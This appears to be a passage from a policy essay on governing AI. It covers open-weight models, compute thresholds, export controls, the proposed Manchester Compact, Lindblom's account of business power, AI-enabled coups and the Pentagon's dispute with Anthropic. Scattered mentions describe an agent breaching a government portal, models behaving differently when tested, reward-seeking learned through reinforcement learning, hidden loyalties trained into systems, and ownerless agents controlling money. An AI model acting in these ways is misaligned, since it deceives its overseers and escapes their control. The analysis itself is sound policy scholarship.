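Australia learned of the breach because OpenAI had kept records of what its agent did, but a company that publishes a model's weights has no records of how other people use them. If someone had carried out the same attack with an open-weight model on rented computers, Services Australia would have received no email about it, and parliament would have had nobody to summon.

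The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and they trail the best publicly available models by some months. Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months in October 2025. They are further behind the strongest models, which the leading developers have not released. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal ran on an unreleased model.

This lag limits what a government can achieve by regulating only the leading developers. If those developers withhold a dangerous capability, others may publish something similar a few months later. The delay can still help if software companies use it to fix their products. But once the weights are public, a ban depends on everyone with a copy obeying it. If 1,000 people have copies and each independently obeys with probability 0.999, the chance that all of them obey is about 0.37.

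Attackers already use open-weight models. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, so a ban on open weights alone would not have stopped them all. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

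Open weights also give a government's political opponents some protection. The government might pressure the few leading developers into denying service to those opponents, but it cannot take away a model they have already downloaded. This protection lasts only as long as they can find computers to run the model on.

### Governing from many centres

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom gave the best-known defence of spreading authority widely. In a polycentric system, overlapping centres of decision can each act independently, but they take account of one another by competing, cooperating and settling disputes. For example, a city, a county and a national agency might share responsibility for the same river.

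In the 1970s Ostrom and her colleagues tested the common belief that merging the many small police departments in American cities would improve policing. They compared similar neighbourhoods served by departments of different sizes and asked residents about their experiences. Small and medium-sized departments generally did at least as well as large ones in direct services such as patrols, and often cost less. Larger organisations were more useful for specialised work such as crime laboratories. Ostrom concluded that the best size for an organisation depends on the task.

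For AI, this would mean letting many governments and agencies try different rules and copy whatever works. A mistake by one of them would do limited damage, and a company or politician who wanted to escape all regulation would have to win over more than one authority.

Ostrom did not claim that having many authorities is enough. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she studied communities that had managed shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations. The successful ones had clear boundaries, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small and rose with repeat offences. A model that anyone can copy has no comparable boundary. In her later work on climate change, Ostrom also acknowledged that polluting activities may move to places with weaker rules, and that some governments will rely on the efforts of others. AI companies could move too, probably more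 easily than a cement works could.

Overlapping authorities can also leave gaps. EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (August 2025) reported an exercise in which 64 experts tested Australian law against five threats from AI. The report's lead author, Greg Sadler, said nobody disputed that the medicines regulator should oversee AI in medical devices or that the aviation regulator should oversee it in aircraft. But the experts found that "no one is in charge" of the wider risks from general-purpose models. A later Australian government report on AI agents identified who could apply particular controls and where nobody currently could, according to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents*.

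The Medicare breach had the same weakness. Australia had a health agency, a cyber security coordinator and an AI Safety Institute, but the health agency did not tell the other two for nine days. Ostrom's argument depends on authorities adjusting to one another, which they cannot do without information.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend diffusion for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. Such technologies can transform society, but they usually take decades to do so. After a method is invented, companies have to build useful products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Safety rules slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. Institutions therefore have time to respond, and people can remain in control by familiar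 means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access.

Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose attempts to keep powerful models in a few hands. Such a policy works only if almost everyone complies, which becomes less likely as models get cheaper to build. It also concentrates power and makes society depend on a few companies, whose failure would affect everyone. They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand misuse wherever it comes from. For example, an email filter that catches fraudulent messages works whether a person, a commercial model or an open-weight model wrote them.

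The National Cyber Security Centre's findings support this recommendation, since ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all the attacks it saw. The Medicare portal breach shows that these precautions are applied unevenly. Kwon described the breach as "not super-sophisticated", yet an agency responsible for a whole country's health insurance was exposed to it.

Critics think that Narayanan and Kapoor have misjudged the pace. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that people often adopt AI before their institutions have approved it, even in serious work. They also expect AI that can do AI research to accelerate progress far more than electricity could have. The large share of businesses now paying for AI gives the critics some support. But Narayanan and Kapoor were mainly thinking of a slower change, the reorganisation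 of workplaces such as hospitals and factories, and a business can pay for AI without reorganising.

Later exchanges narrowed the disagreement. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to their essay, explaining that "normal" did not mean unimportant or predictable. Two months later they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with several of their critics. The two sides agreed that AI should not yet control critical systems, and that more transparency and auditing would help. They also agreed that a system able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, but still disagreed about how likely that was. If it does arrive soon, institutions will not have the decades in which they were supposed to adapt.

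### Proposals to decentralise AI

Leicht's *The New AI Policy Frontier* surveys proposals to make AI more decentralised than it would otherwise become. They include AI that assists workers instead of replacing them, measures that spread the economic gains before inequality grows, and public institutions that give citizens a more effective voice. The technical proposals favour models that follow the wishes of individual users and are small enough to run on local machines. Proponents fear that ordinary people could lose economic and then political influence without anyone having planned it.

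Leicht sympathises with these ideas but sees three political obstacles. Companies may earn more from AI that works alone. Teams of people and chess programs outperformed programs alone for only a short time, and the same could happen in many jobs. Leading developers are already concentrating on independent agents, which also make it harder for customers to switch to a competitor.

Public support is uncertain too. A worker who has to keep up with an AI assistant is constantly reminded that they are becoming obsolete, and might prefer a secure job with little to do or a payment from the state. Leicht therefore thinks supporters need small practical successes to point to and allies whom people already trust, including unions and political parties.

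Governments are the third obstacle, because they would have to give up some of their ability to intervene. They already know that AI is important, and Leicht thinks they have mostly allowed technologies to decentralise when they did not yet understand how important those technologies were. The United States, for example, helped spread authority over the internet among many participants and later tried, mostly without success, to recover some of it.

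Some safety researchers object that none of these proposals would reliably prevent a catastrophe. Leicht partly agrees, but replies that many catastrophic scenarios include a breakdown of political and economic institutions, so strengthening those institutions would also reduce the danger. This reply is more convincing for a slow loss of control than for a sudden one, and stronger institutions would not help much against a single user with a dangerous open-weight model. Leicht also says that supporters of decentralisation must explain what would happen if a rival country kept its AI centralised and gained a military advantage. That will be difficult if, as Leicht suspects, the best systems for business are also the best for war.

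## Where in the supply chain rules can still bind

A government does not have to supervise everyone who uses AI if it can regulate something they all depend on. A point of control is a stage of the supply chain with so few actors that a rule applied there affects everything after it. Four questions help to identify one:

1. Are there few actors? In the earlier example, a ban on eight interchangeable suppliers held with a probability of 0.43. With three equally law-abiding suppliers, the probability would be 0.73.
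2. Would customers need a long time to find or build a substitute?
3. Can outsiders see the activity?
4. Can some state enforce its law against the actors or their property?

Voters may want a rule that only another state has the jurisdiction to impose. Australia, for example, has no leading chip maker or frontier developer of its own to regulate.

| Stage | Few actors? | Slow to replace? | Visible? | Under whose law? |
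|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | Yes, many years | Sales are, later whereabouts less so | Mainly Taiwan, South Korea, the US and the Netherlands |
| Data centres and power | Fairly few | Yes, but other sites exist | The building is, its calculations are not | Wherever the building stands |
| Cloud access | Fairly few | Partly | To the provider | Mostly the US |
| Finance | No | No | Partly | Many countries |
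| Government purchasing | One buyer per government | Developers have other customers | Yes | The buyer's own |
| Liability | No limit on number | Not applicable | Usually only after harm | Wherever a court can reach the company |

### Chips and export controls

Chips come closest to passing all four tests. TSMC has a large share of chip production, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A competitor would need many years to replace either. Since October 2022 the United States has used this dependence to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment. The Dutch government has also kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China. OpenAI wants tighter American controls with fewer loopholes, which would also hamper its Chinese competitors.

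The controls have probably limited the size of Chinese training runs. The largest run for a released Chinese model used roughly 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to Epoch AI estimates in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). But ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers only six to seven months behind American companies, and 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow those companies closely, for instance by training on the output of American models.

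Export controls on chips do not disable those already delivered. They also miss smuggled chips and, unless the rules also cover rentals, chips that a company rents in a third country.

Governments can also apply export controls to finished models. The legal publication Lawfare reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used such controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The order worked quickly because one American company controlled all access to the models. In *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, Manthorpe describes "a major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States. Their governments had no say in the order and no quick substitute for the models.

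### Data centres and electricity

A large data centre is hard to hide and needs land, permits and a lot of electricity, so public authorities can refuse it or set conditions before anyone depends on it. Dozens of American communities voted on such restrictions in November 2026. But a company refused in one county can apply in the next, and xAI installed its own gas turbines in Memphis while it waited for a larger grid connection.

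Planning law can therefore slow the growth of computing capacity, but it cannot distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, because a data centre's electricity use does not reveal what it computes. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give the state somewhat more insight. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the bill brings data centres under cyber security rules and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These measures would help if someone attacked a data centre, but might not if an AI agent running in one attacked somebody else.

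### Cloud access

A cloud provider can close a customer's account within minutes. It also knows who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long, so it can often recognise a large training run without reading the customer's data. A law could require providers to verify and report such customers, as the US Commerce Department proposed for foreign ones in January 2024.

This would cover most of the computing done by OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their hardware. It would miss Google and Meta, which own theirs, unless the law also applied to a company's internal use. A customer could try to avoid notice by splitting a job among several providers, though the job would run more slowly. People who run open-weight models on a few machines would rarely stand out from ordinary customers.

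### Finance, government purchasing and liability

Frontier AI developers need enormous investment, but they have many investors to choose from. A US Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 bars Americans from financing some Chinese AI development, but Chinese developers can still raise money at home. Financial regulators are better placed to obtain information, because companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose serious risks to their business.

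A government controls what it buys. OpenAI proposes that US federal agencies use only frontier systems that have gone through a recognised safety evaluation, and that they not buy products that rely on unevaluated systems for sensitive work. A developer that wanted these contracts would have to have its systems tested, and it might well sell the same tested product to everyone else. But a developer with enough private customers could ignore the rule. A government can also use its purchases to demand fewer safeguards, as the US Department of Defense did in its dispute with Anthropic.

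Liability law can reach any company with assets that a court can seize. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $10 million and reduces the chance of a $5 billion accident by one percentage point. It is worth taking because it prevents $50 million of expected harm. But if victims can identify the developer and win in court only one time in ten, the precaution saves the developer just $5 million in expected damages, so the developer has no financial reason to take it.

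The incentive weakens further if an accident could cost more than the company is worth, since nobody can collect the difference. Liability also has little effect on anonymous users of open-weight models, but it has more on large developers with valuable businesses. OpenAI itself says the law should not give companies a blanket exemption from responsibility.

### Rules triggered by training compute

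A law about frontier models has to specify which models it covers. Legislators have often used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. A developer can estimate it beforehand from the number of parameters in use and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 training operations.

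The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A 2023 executive order by President Biden and California's SB 53 both used a threshold of 10^26. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) describes a bill that would pause work above 10^25. Such thresholds exempt most small companies, and a developer knows before training starts whether it must comply.

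But developers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes *C* operations today will take *C*/6^*t* after *t* years:

| | Operations for the same capability | H100 chips for a 100-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^25 | about 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
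| In one year | 1.7 × 10^24 | about 480 | 0.7 megawatts |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10^23 | about 80 | 0.1 megawatts |

The last two columns assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. After two years the job would fit on ten servers, which are much harder to find than a data centre. Even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, reaching the same capability would by then take about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, far below the threshold.

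Some frontier models have already fallen below the higher threshold. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. On the assumptions above, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy 29,000 H100s for 100 days. That is about 2.4% of the compute Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

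Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the figures, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (ITHome). A regulator would therefore need access to company records to enforce a compute threshold. McCandlish also said that the rules did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face because they relied on the 10^26 threshold. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, although it expects this to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

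Kaplan's statement leaves open how much computation the very strongest models used. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's most capable models may still have needed more than 10^26 operations. If dangerous abilities appear only in models trained with that much computation, monitoring would work for a while longer.

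Lowering a threshold tenfold offsets only about 15 months of sixfold annual improvement. A legislature could let a regulator lower it every year, but the rule would then cover more and more organisations, until the regulator was no longer supervising only a few. A compute threshold can therefore delay the spread of a particular capability and give society time to prepare, but it cannot contain that capability permanently.

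### Alternatives to a compute threshold

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of the research organisation METR who thought this measure was much better than compute alone because it also reflects gains in efficiency.

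Kaplan objects that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage where a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to IT之家's report on Anthropic's reply. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Such a limit might also lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to pursue rewards in ways nobody wanted.

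A threshold can instead depend on what the finished model can do. Regulators could apply stricter rules to any model that can break into a well-defended network, however cheaply its developer trained it. But the developer learns whether a model can do this only after training it, and the model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, adds that, unlike the Celsius scale, no scale of AI capability has equal steps. This is a serious problem for a law that limits how fast capability may grow, but less so for one that applies when a model can complete a specified task.

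Size thresholds apply to the company, not the model. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A large company cannot escape such a rule by training more efficiently, but a small company with a dangerous model can fall below the threshold. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit all the compute that a company spends on improving capabilities, so dividing the work into smaller runs would not evade the limit. Inspectors would have to decide which work counts, and Westover and Sheffield would rather include some harmless activities than let companies relabel harmful ones.

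Each of these measures misses something different, so a law could apply to any developer that met one of them. Kaplan would combine capability tests with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and would have outside auditors work inside the companies. Developers would also wait before using a new model to build its successor. These arrangements would be harder to evade than a single numerical threshold, but they require many more skilled inspectors.

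### Whether companies would leave

Torben Iversen and David Soskice argue in *Democracy and Prosperity* (2019) that companies in advanced industries cannot easily move abroad, though governments often hesitate to regulate for fear that they will. These companies depend on workers who learn their skills through experience and from colleagues. The workers live in particular cities, near other employers, universities and their families, and a company cannot easily move them all or replace them elsewhere. Governments that provide education and infrastructure can therefore tax and regulate these companies without losing them. Iversen and Soskice also think that voters reward governments for keeping such industries successful, so democracy and advanced capitalism support each other.

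Frontier AI fits this account fairly well so far. The leading American developers are based in or near San Francisco, and Google DeepMind is based in London. Chip factories and data centres are even harder to move than researchers.

A finished model, however, is a file that its developer can copy to another country in hours. The argument also assumes that companies need skilled people. Britain's AI Security Institute warns of an accelerating trend of companies using AI to build their next models, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If AI takes over most of the research, a developer will have less reason to stay near particular researchers. The developer will still need chips and electricity, so the location of hardware will matter more.

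A developer must follow a market's rules about what it sells there, even if it moves its headquarters elsewhere. A company based in Singapore, for example, has to follow European law when it serves European customers. It can avoid those rules by giving up the revenue from that market, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its models from the European Union because of regulatory uncertainty. Large markets can therefore enforce sales rules more easily than small ones. Rules on how companies may train models are easier to avoid, because a developer might train them elsewhere.

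According to ChinaTalk's study of a slowdown, stricter rules are less likely than many people think to let foreign competitors overtake the companies that obey them. Suppose Chinese developers save six months by learning from American models. If American companies held each new model back for another six months of safety tests, Chinese developers would also have to wait longer to learn from it, so the gap between the best models in each country might hardly change. Limits on American compute would shrink the lead more, though probably not eliminate it. These estimates assume that Chinese developers cannot get the same knowledge from stolen secrets or published research, and would be less useful if China started to lead in some areas.

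### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control list. Six would be banned from export and 17 would require a licence, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists AI that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure among the technologies covered by the proposed bans.

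A developer would need a licence to export a model's core technology, including its weights, if the model reached 10^26 training operations or two trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety. No released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk, but four had passed two trillion parameters. Developers could keep a model just below the parameter threshold. The top-ten rule would not weaken as efficiency improves, because there will always be ten leading models, but the ministries have not said whose ranking counts.

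China's proposed AI export controls could bind Chinese companies only before they publish new weights, and the draft exempts technology already in the public domain. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. Installing a covered model on computers abroad, however, would count as an export, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

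It is unclear how strictly China would treat open-weight releases. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the commerce ministry promised automatic licences for exports involving open-source development. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the export controls as a proposal. Only a temporary duty to register exports is in force.

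Chinese companies nevertheless became more cautious. Alibaba released its latest flagship model without the weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Hackers had recently used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries, so the proposed ban may not have been the companies' only reason.

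China has shown that it will pursue companies that move abroad. The AI start-up Manus had already moved from China to Singapore when Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. The draft would bring similar sales under export law. This control is effective but not democratic, because Chinese voters cannot replace the ministers responsible. People in democracies could benefit from fewer dangerous open-weight models, but they would have no influence over which ones China withheld.

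### The proposed Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to reach an agreement that would cover several countries at once. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. It would have four aims:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly.
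- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public, and malicious users cannot get hold of it.

Burnham hopes to secure agreement at a summit in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a compute threshold drafted now would have to fall to about one-sixth of its level by the summit to cover the same capabilities.

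The G20 includes the United States, China, South Korea, Japan and the European Union, so its members have jurisdiction over most points of control. Taiwan, where TSMC makes its most advanced chips, is not a member. The G20 also cannot pass laws or punish its members. Turobov (2025), in *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, notes that the G20's 2019 AI principles were non-binding. The compact would probably be non-binding too unless each member wrote its terms into national law.

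The United States has jurisdiction over most frontier developers, and President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Without American support, the compact could still help other countries adopt compatible rules for companies that sell to them. Britain's Parliament could also act without the G20 and make the duties to disclose risks, report incidents and accept independent checks legally binding on London-based Google DeepMind.

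## How concentrated control of AI could erode democracy

Points of control make AI easier to regulate because only a few companies hold them, but they also give bargaining power to those companies and to any government that can command them. Control is concentrated when one actor or a small group can decide an outcome alone. Such concentration could weaken democracy if AI companies become too important for elected governments to overrule, or if presidents and prime ministers use AI to bypass the people who normally restrain them.

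### Why governments defer to business

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic account of business power in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, private companies decide where to build, whom to hire and which technologies to develop. Everyone depends on those decisions, and a government that presides over high unemployment is likely to lose the next election. The government cannot order companies to invest, so it has to attract them with low taxes, subsidies or light regulation. Ministers therefore consider what companies want without being asked. Lindblom's mechanism would work without donations or lobbying, though AI companies also spend money on election campaigns.

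Lindblom explained in *The Market as Prison* (1982) that companies can punish a government for a law without anyone planning it. If the law makes investment less profitable, companies invest less for ordinary commercial reasons, and people lose their jobs.

AI spending probably strengthens this mechanism. Annual spending on AI hardware is now somewhat less than 1% of world GDP, and a handful of companies decide where most of it goes. Governments also fear falling behind other countries. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk consultancy RANE, warned that American limits on releasing new models could slow innovation and hand Chinese companies a victory. A government that believes this will hesitate to regulate even if no company has threatened to leave.

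On the other hand, a finished data centre employs few people and cannot move. A local politician therefore has less to lose by refusing one than by refusing a car factory. If AI replaces many workers, investment in AI might even lose a government votes.

Business also loses more often than Lindblom's argument suggests. In *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989), the political scientist David Vogel described how Congress passed a series of environmental, consumer and workplace safety laws in the 1960s and early 1970s despite opposition from large companies. Business regained its influence later in the 1970s, when the economy was weaker. AI companies would probably have the most influence if their investment were all that kept a weak economy growing.

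Lindblom's argument is also about business as a whole. A single company has much less protection, because a government can punish one AI developer at little economic cost if the others keep investing, as the Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 suggests.

### The claim that democratic oversight is an illusion

Lindblom thought democracies restrain business too little. In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), the legal theorist Veitch argues that democracies cannot hold AI to account at all.

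Veitch argues that voters never had much power over economic decisions, because constitutions protect private property. Veitch adds that large companies can move between countries, while enforcement is divided among many small agencies, and that governments have their own reasons to keep the use of AI secret because they buy it for surveillance and defence.

Law divides conduct into legal and illegal and threatens to punish illegal conduct. An autonomous AI agent is not a legal person and does not fear prison, so Veitch calls its power "a-legal", meaning neither legal nor illegal. Legal threats would have no effect on it. Dictatorships would have the same problem, because they could not frighten an agent into obedience or rely on its loyalty. Veitch concludes that anyone who thinks democracy is the answer has "asked the wrong question".

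Horses can't understand statutes, so legislators made owners pay for the damage their horses caused. A court can likewise fine the company that runs an AI agent, and the company can switch the agent off. After the Medicare portal breach, Australia knew which company was responsible, but it had no law requiring OpenAI to report the breach. It now plans to pass one.

The argument about property is also too broad, because it implies that Congress could not have passed the laws Vogel describes. Veitch accepts that the law has sometimes changed to protect people, for instance from domestic violence, but replies that restraining AI in this way would mean giving up property rights and other foundations of a capitalist economy. However, product safety laws and taxes have restricted owners for more than a century without abolishing ownership.

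Veitch is more persuasive about agents that nobody runs. Some developers are connecting AI agents to blockchains, which are shared records that many computers maintain, so that an agent can control money and computing power by itself. A court might then have nobody to fine, and although the agent would still need chips and electricity, the authorities would have to find the machines before they could shut them down. Veitch's point about secrecy is also good, because a government that uses AI against its own citizens has little reason to let them inspect the AI.

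### Rulers who need fewer people

A ruler normally needs thousands of people to carry out a major order, and any of them may refuse. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's commanders refused, and the coup collapsed within days.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that AI could remove this protection. If AI does the work of soldiers, analysts and officials, whoever commands it no longer needs those people's cooperation. Suppose an illegal order requires 100 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing or alerting others. The chance that nobody does is about 37%. If AI reduces the number of people needed to five, the chance rises to about 95%.

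Davidson and colleagues describe three main dangers. A leader could have AI systems built to obey him rather than the law. Someone involved in training could give a system a hidden loyalty, which might go unnoticed until the army depended on it. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and gain an unmatched advantage in planning or cyberattacks. The leader of an AI company might attempt any of these, but a head of state would have the advantage of already commanding an army.

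Suggested precautions include training AI to refuse to help with a coup, having independent experts look for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful systems. The US Senate, which approves the president's most senior appointments, could also extend that power to major government AI deployments. It does not vote on junior officials, partly because each can do only limited harm. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues for rethinking this arrangement because one AI system could eventually do the work of an entire bureaucracy.

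No one has yet used AI to carry out a coup, so the argument depends on what AI will be able to do. Armies adopt new systems slowly, and even a largely automated army would need people to maintain its systems. AI could also help auditors and journalists discover abuses. A well-trained model might refuse illegal orders more reliably than a frightened soldier, though someone would have to decide which orders it may refuse.

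### AI compliance systems after a change of government

A government may be able to escape the limits on its power without openly breaking the law. Peterson (2026) explains in *AI Governance under Political Turnover* how systems that one government builds to keep its use of AI lawful could help a later government abuse its power.

An agency that uses AI to make decisions has to show that its decisions comply with the law. It therefore sets standard criteria, keeps records and checks each proposed decision, which either passes or goes to further review. These checks make obvious violations easier to catch, but officials also learn from them what will pass. A new government could draft an order, run it through the checks and reword it until it passed.

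Peterson imagines a leader who wants to turn a regulatory agency against political opponents. If people do the agency's work, the leader has to persuade many of them to apply the rules selectively, and one of them may tell a newspaper. If AI does most of it, the leader only has to find a justification that passes the checks and can then use it in thousands of cases.

Peterson turns this into a mathematical model. Let *x* be the share of official decisions that go through AI-assisted review, and let *s* be the degree of standardisation, from 0 to 1. The probability that an authoritarian government finds a damaging action that passes the checks is

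1 − e^(−(μ + η*xs*))

Here μ stands for weaknesses that exist without the system, and η for how easily insiders can exploit the system. If open lawbreaking succeeds with probability *F*, the probability that at least one of the two methods succeeds is

1 − (1 − *F*) × e^(−(μ + η*xs*))

Standardisation reduces *F* but makes the checks easier to learn. The numbers in this example are invented: *x* = 0.8, μ = 0.05, η = 1 and *F* = 0.6 × e^(−4*s*).

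| Standardisation (*s*) | Open lawbreaking succeeds | Abuse that passes the checks succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 5% | 62% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 22% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 36% | 41% |
| 1 | 1% | 57% | 58% |

Some standardisation helps a great deal because it prevents open abuse. Beyond that point, more standardisation does little except help insiders learn the system. Peterson recommends limiting how many versions of a decision politicians can test, separating the reviewers from the officials who carry out decisions, and reversing abuses quickly. If these safeguards halved η, the final figure in the table would fall from 58% to 37%.

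Peterson has no data from real governments, so nobody knows where the turning point lies. Peterson also accepts that clearer rules could cancel the effect, because they might leave fewer doubtful cases to exploit. But the model identifies a problem that an audit of the current government would miss. A later democratic government might not fully solve it, because public services would by then depend on the system.

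### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government tried to overrule Anthropic's decision about what its Claude models could be used for. US defence and intelligence agencies had used the models since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

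That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats conflicted, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use and the second implied that the military could not do without it.

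On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline expired, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Several agencies cut off access the same day. On 3 March Hegseth signed formal determinations against the company under two laws. The next morning Emil Michael, one of his under secretaries, emailed Amodei about the contract, saying they were "very close".

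The administration defended its position on democratic grounds. Hegseth said that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The Pentagon denied wanting mass surveillance or weapons that operated without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. It did not want a supplier to decide during a war which lawful operations it could carry out. Michael said that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call for permission whenever it needed an exception to the restrictions. Thayer (2026) similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may refuse the government's business, but the military cannot plan around a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of an essential product.

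This is a reasonable objection to giving companies a veto, but Anthropic had no technical means of exercising one during an operation. Once it had delivered a model, it could not see the military's requests, change the model or shut it down. The restrictions were contract terms, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth's ban on contractors went much further than changing suppliers.

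Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures later that month and ruled them unlawful on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other determination in April and upheld it 2–1 on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the two courts reached different results.

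| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law in question | A procurement provision dating from 2010 | A supply chain security act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's criticism | Because of a contract dispute |
| Was Anthropic entitled to a hearing first? | Yes | No, a later one was enough |

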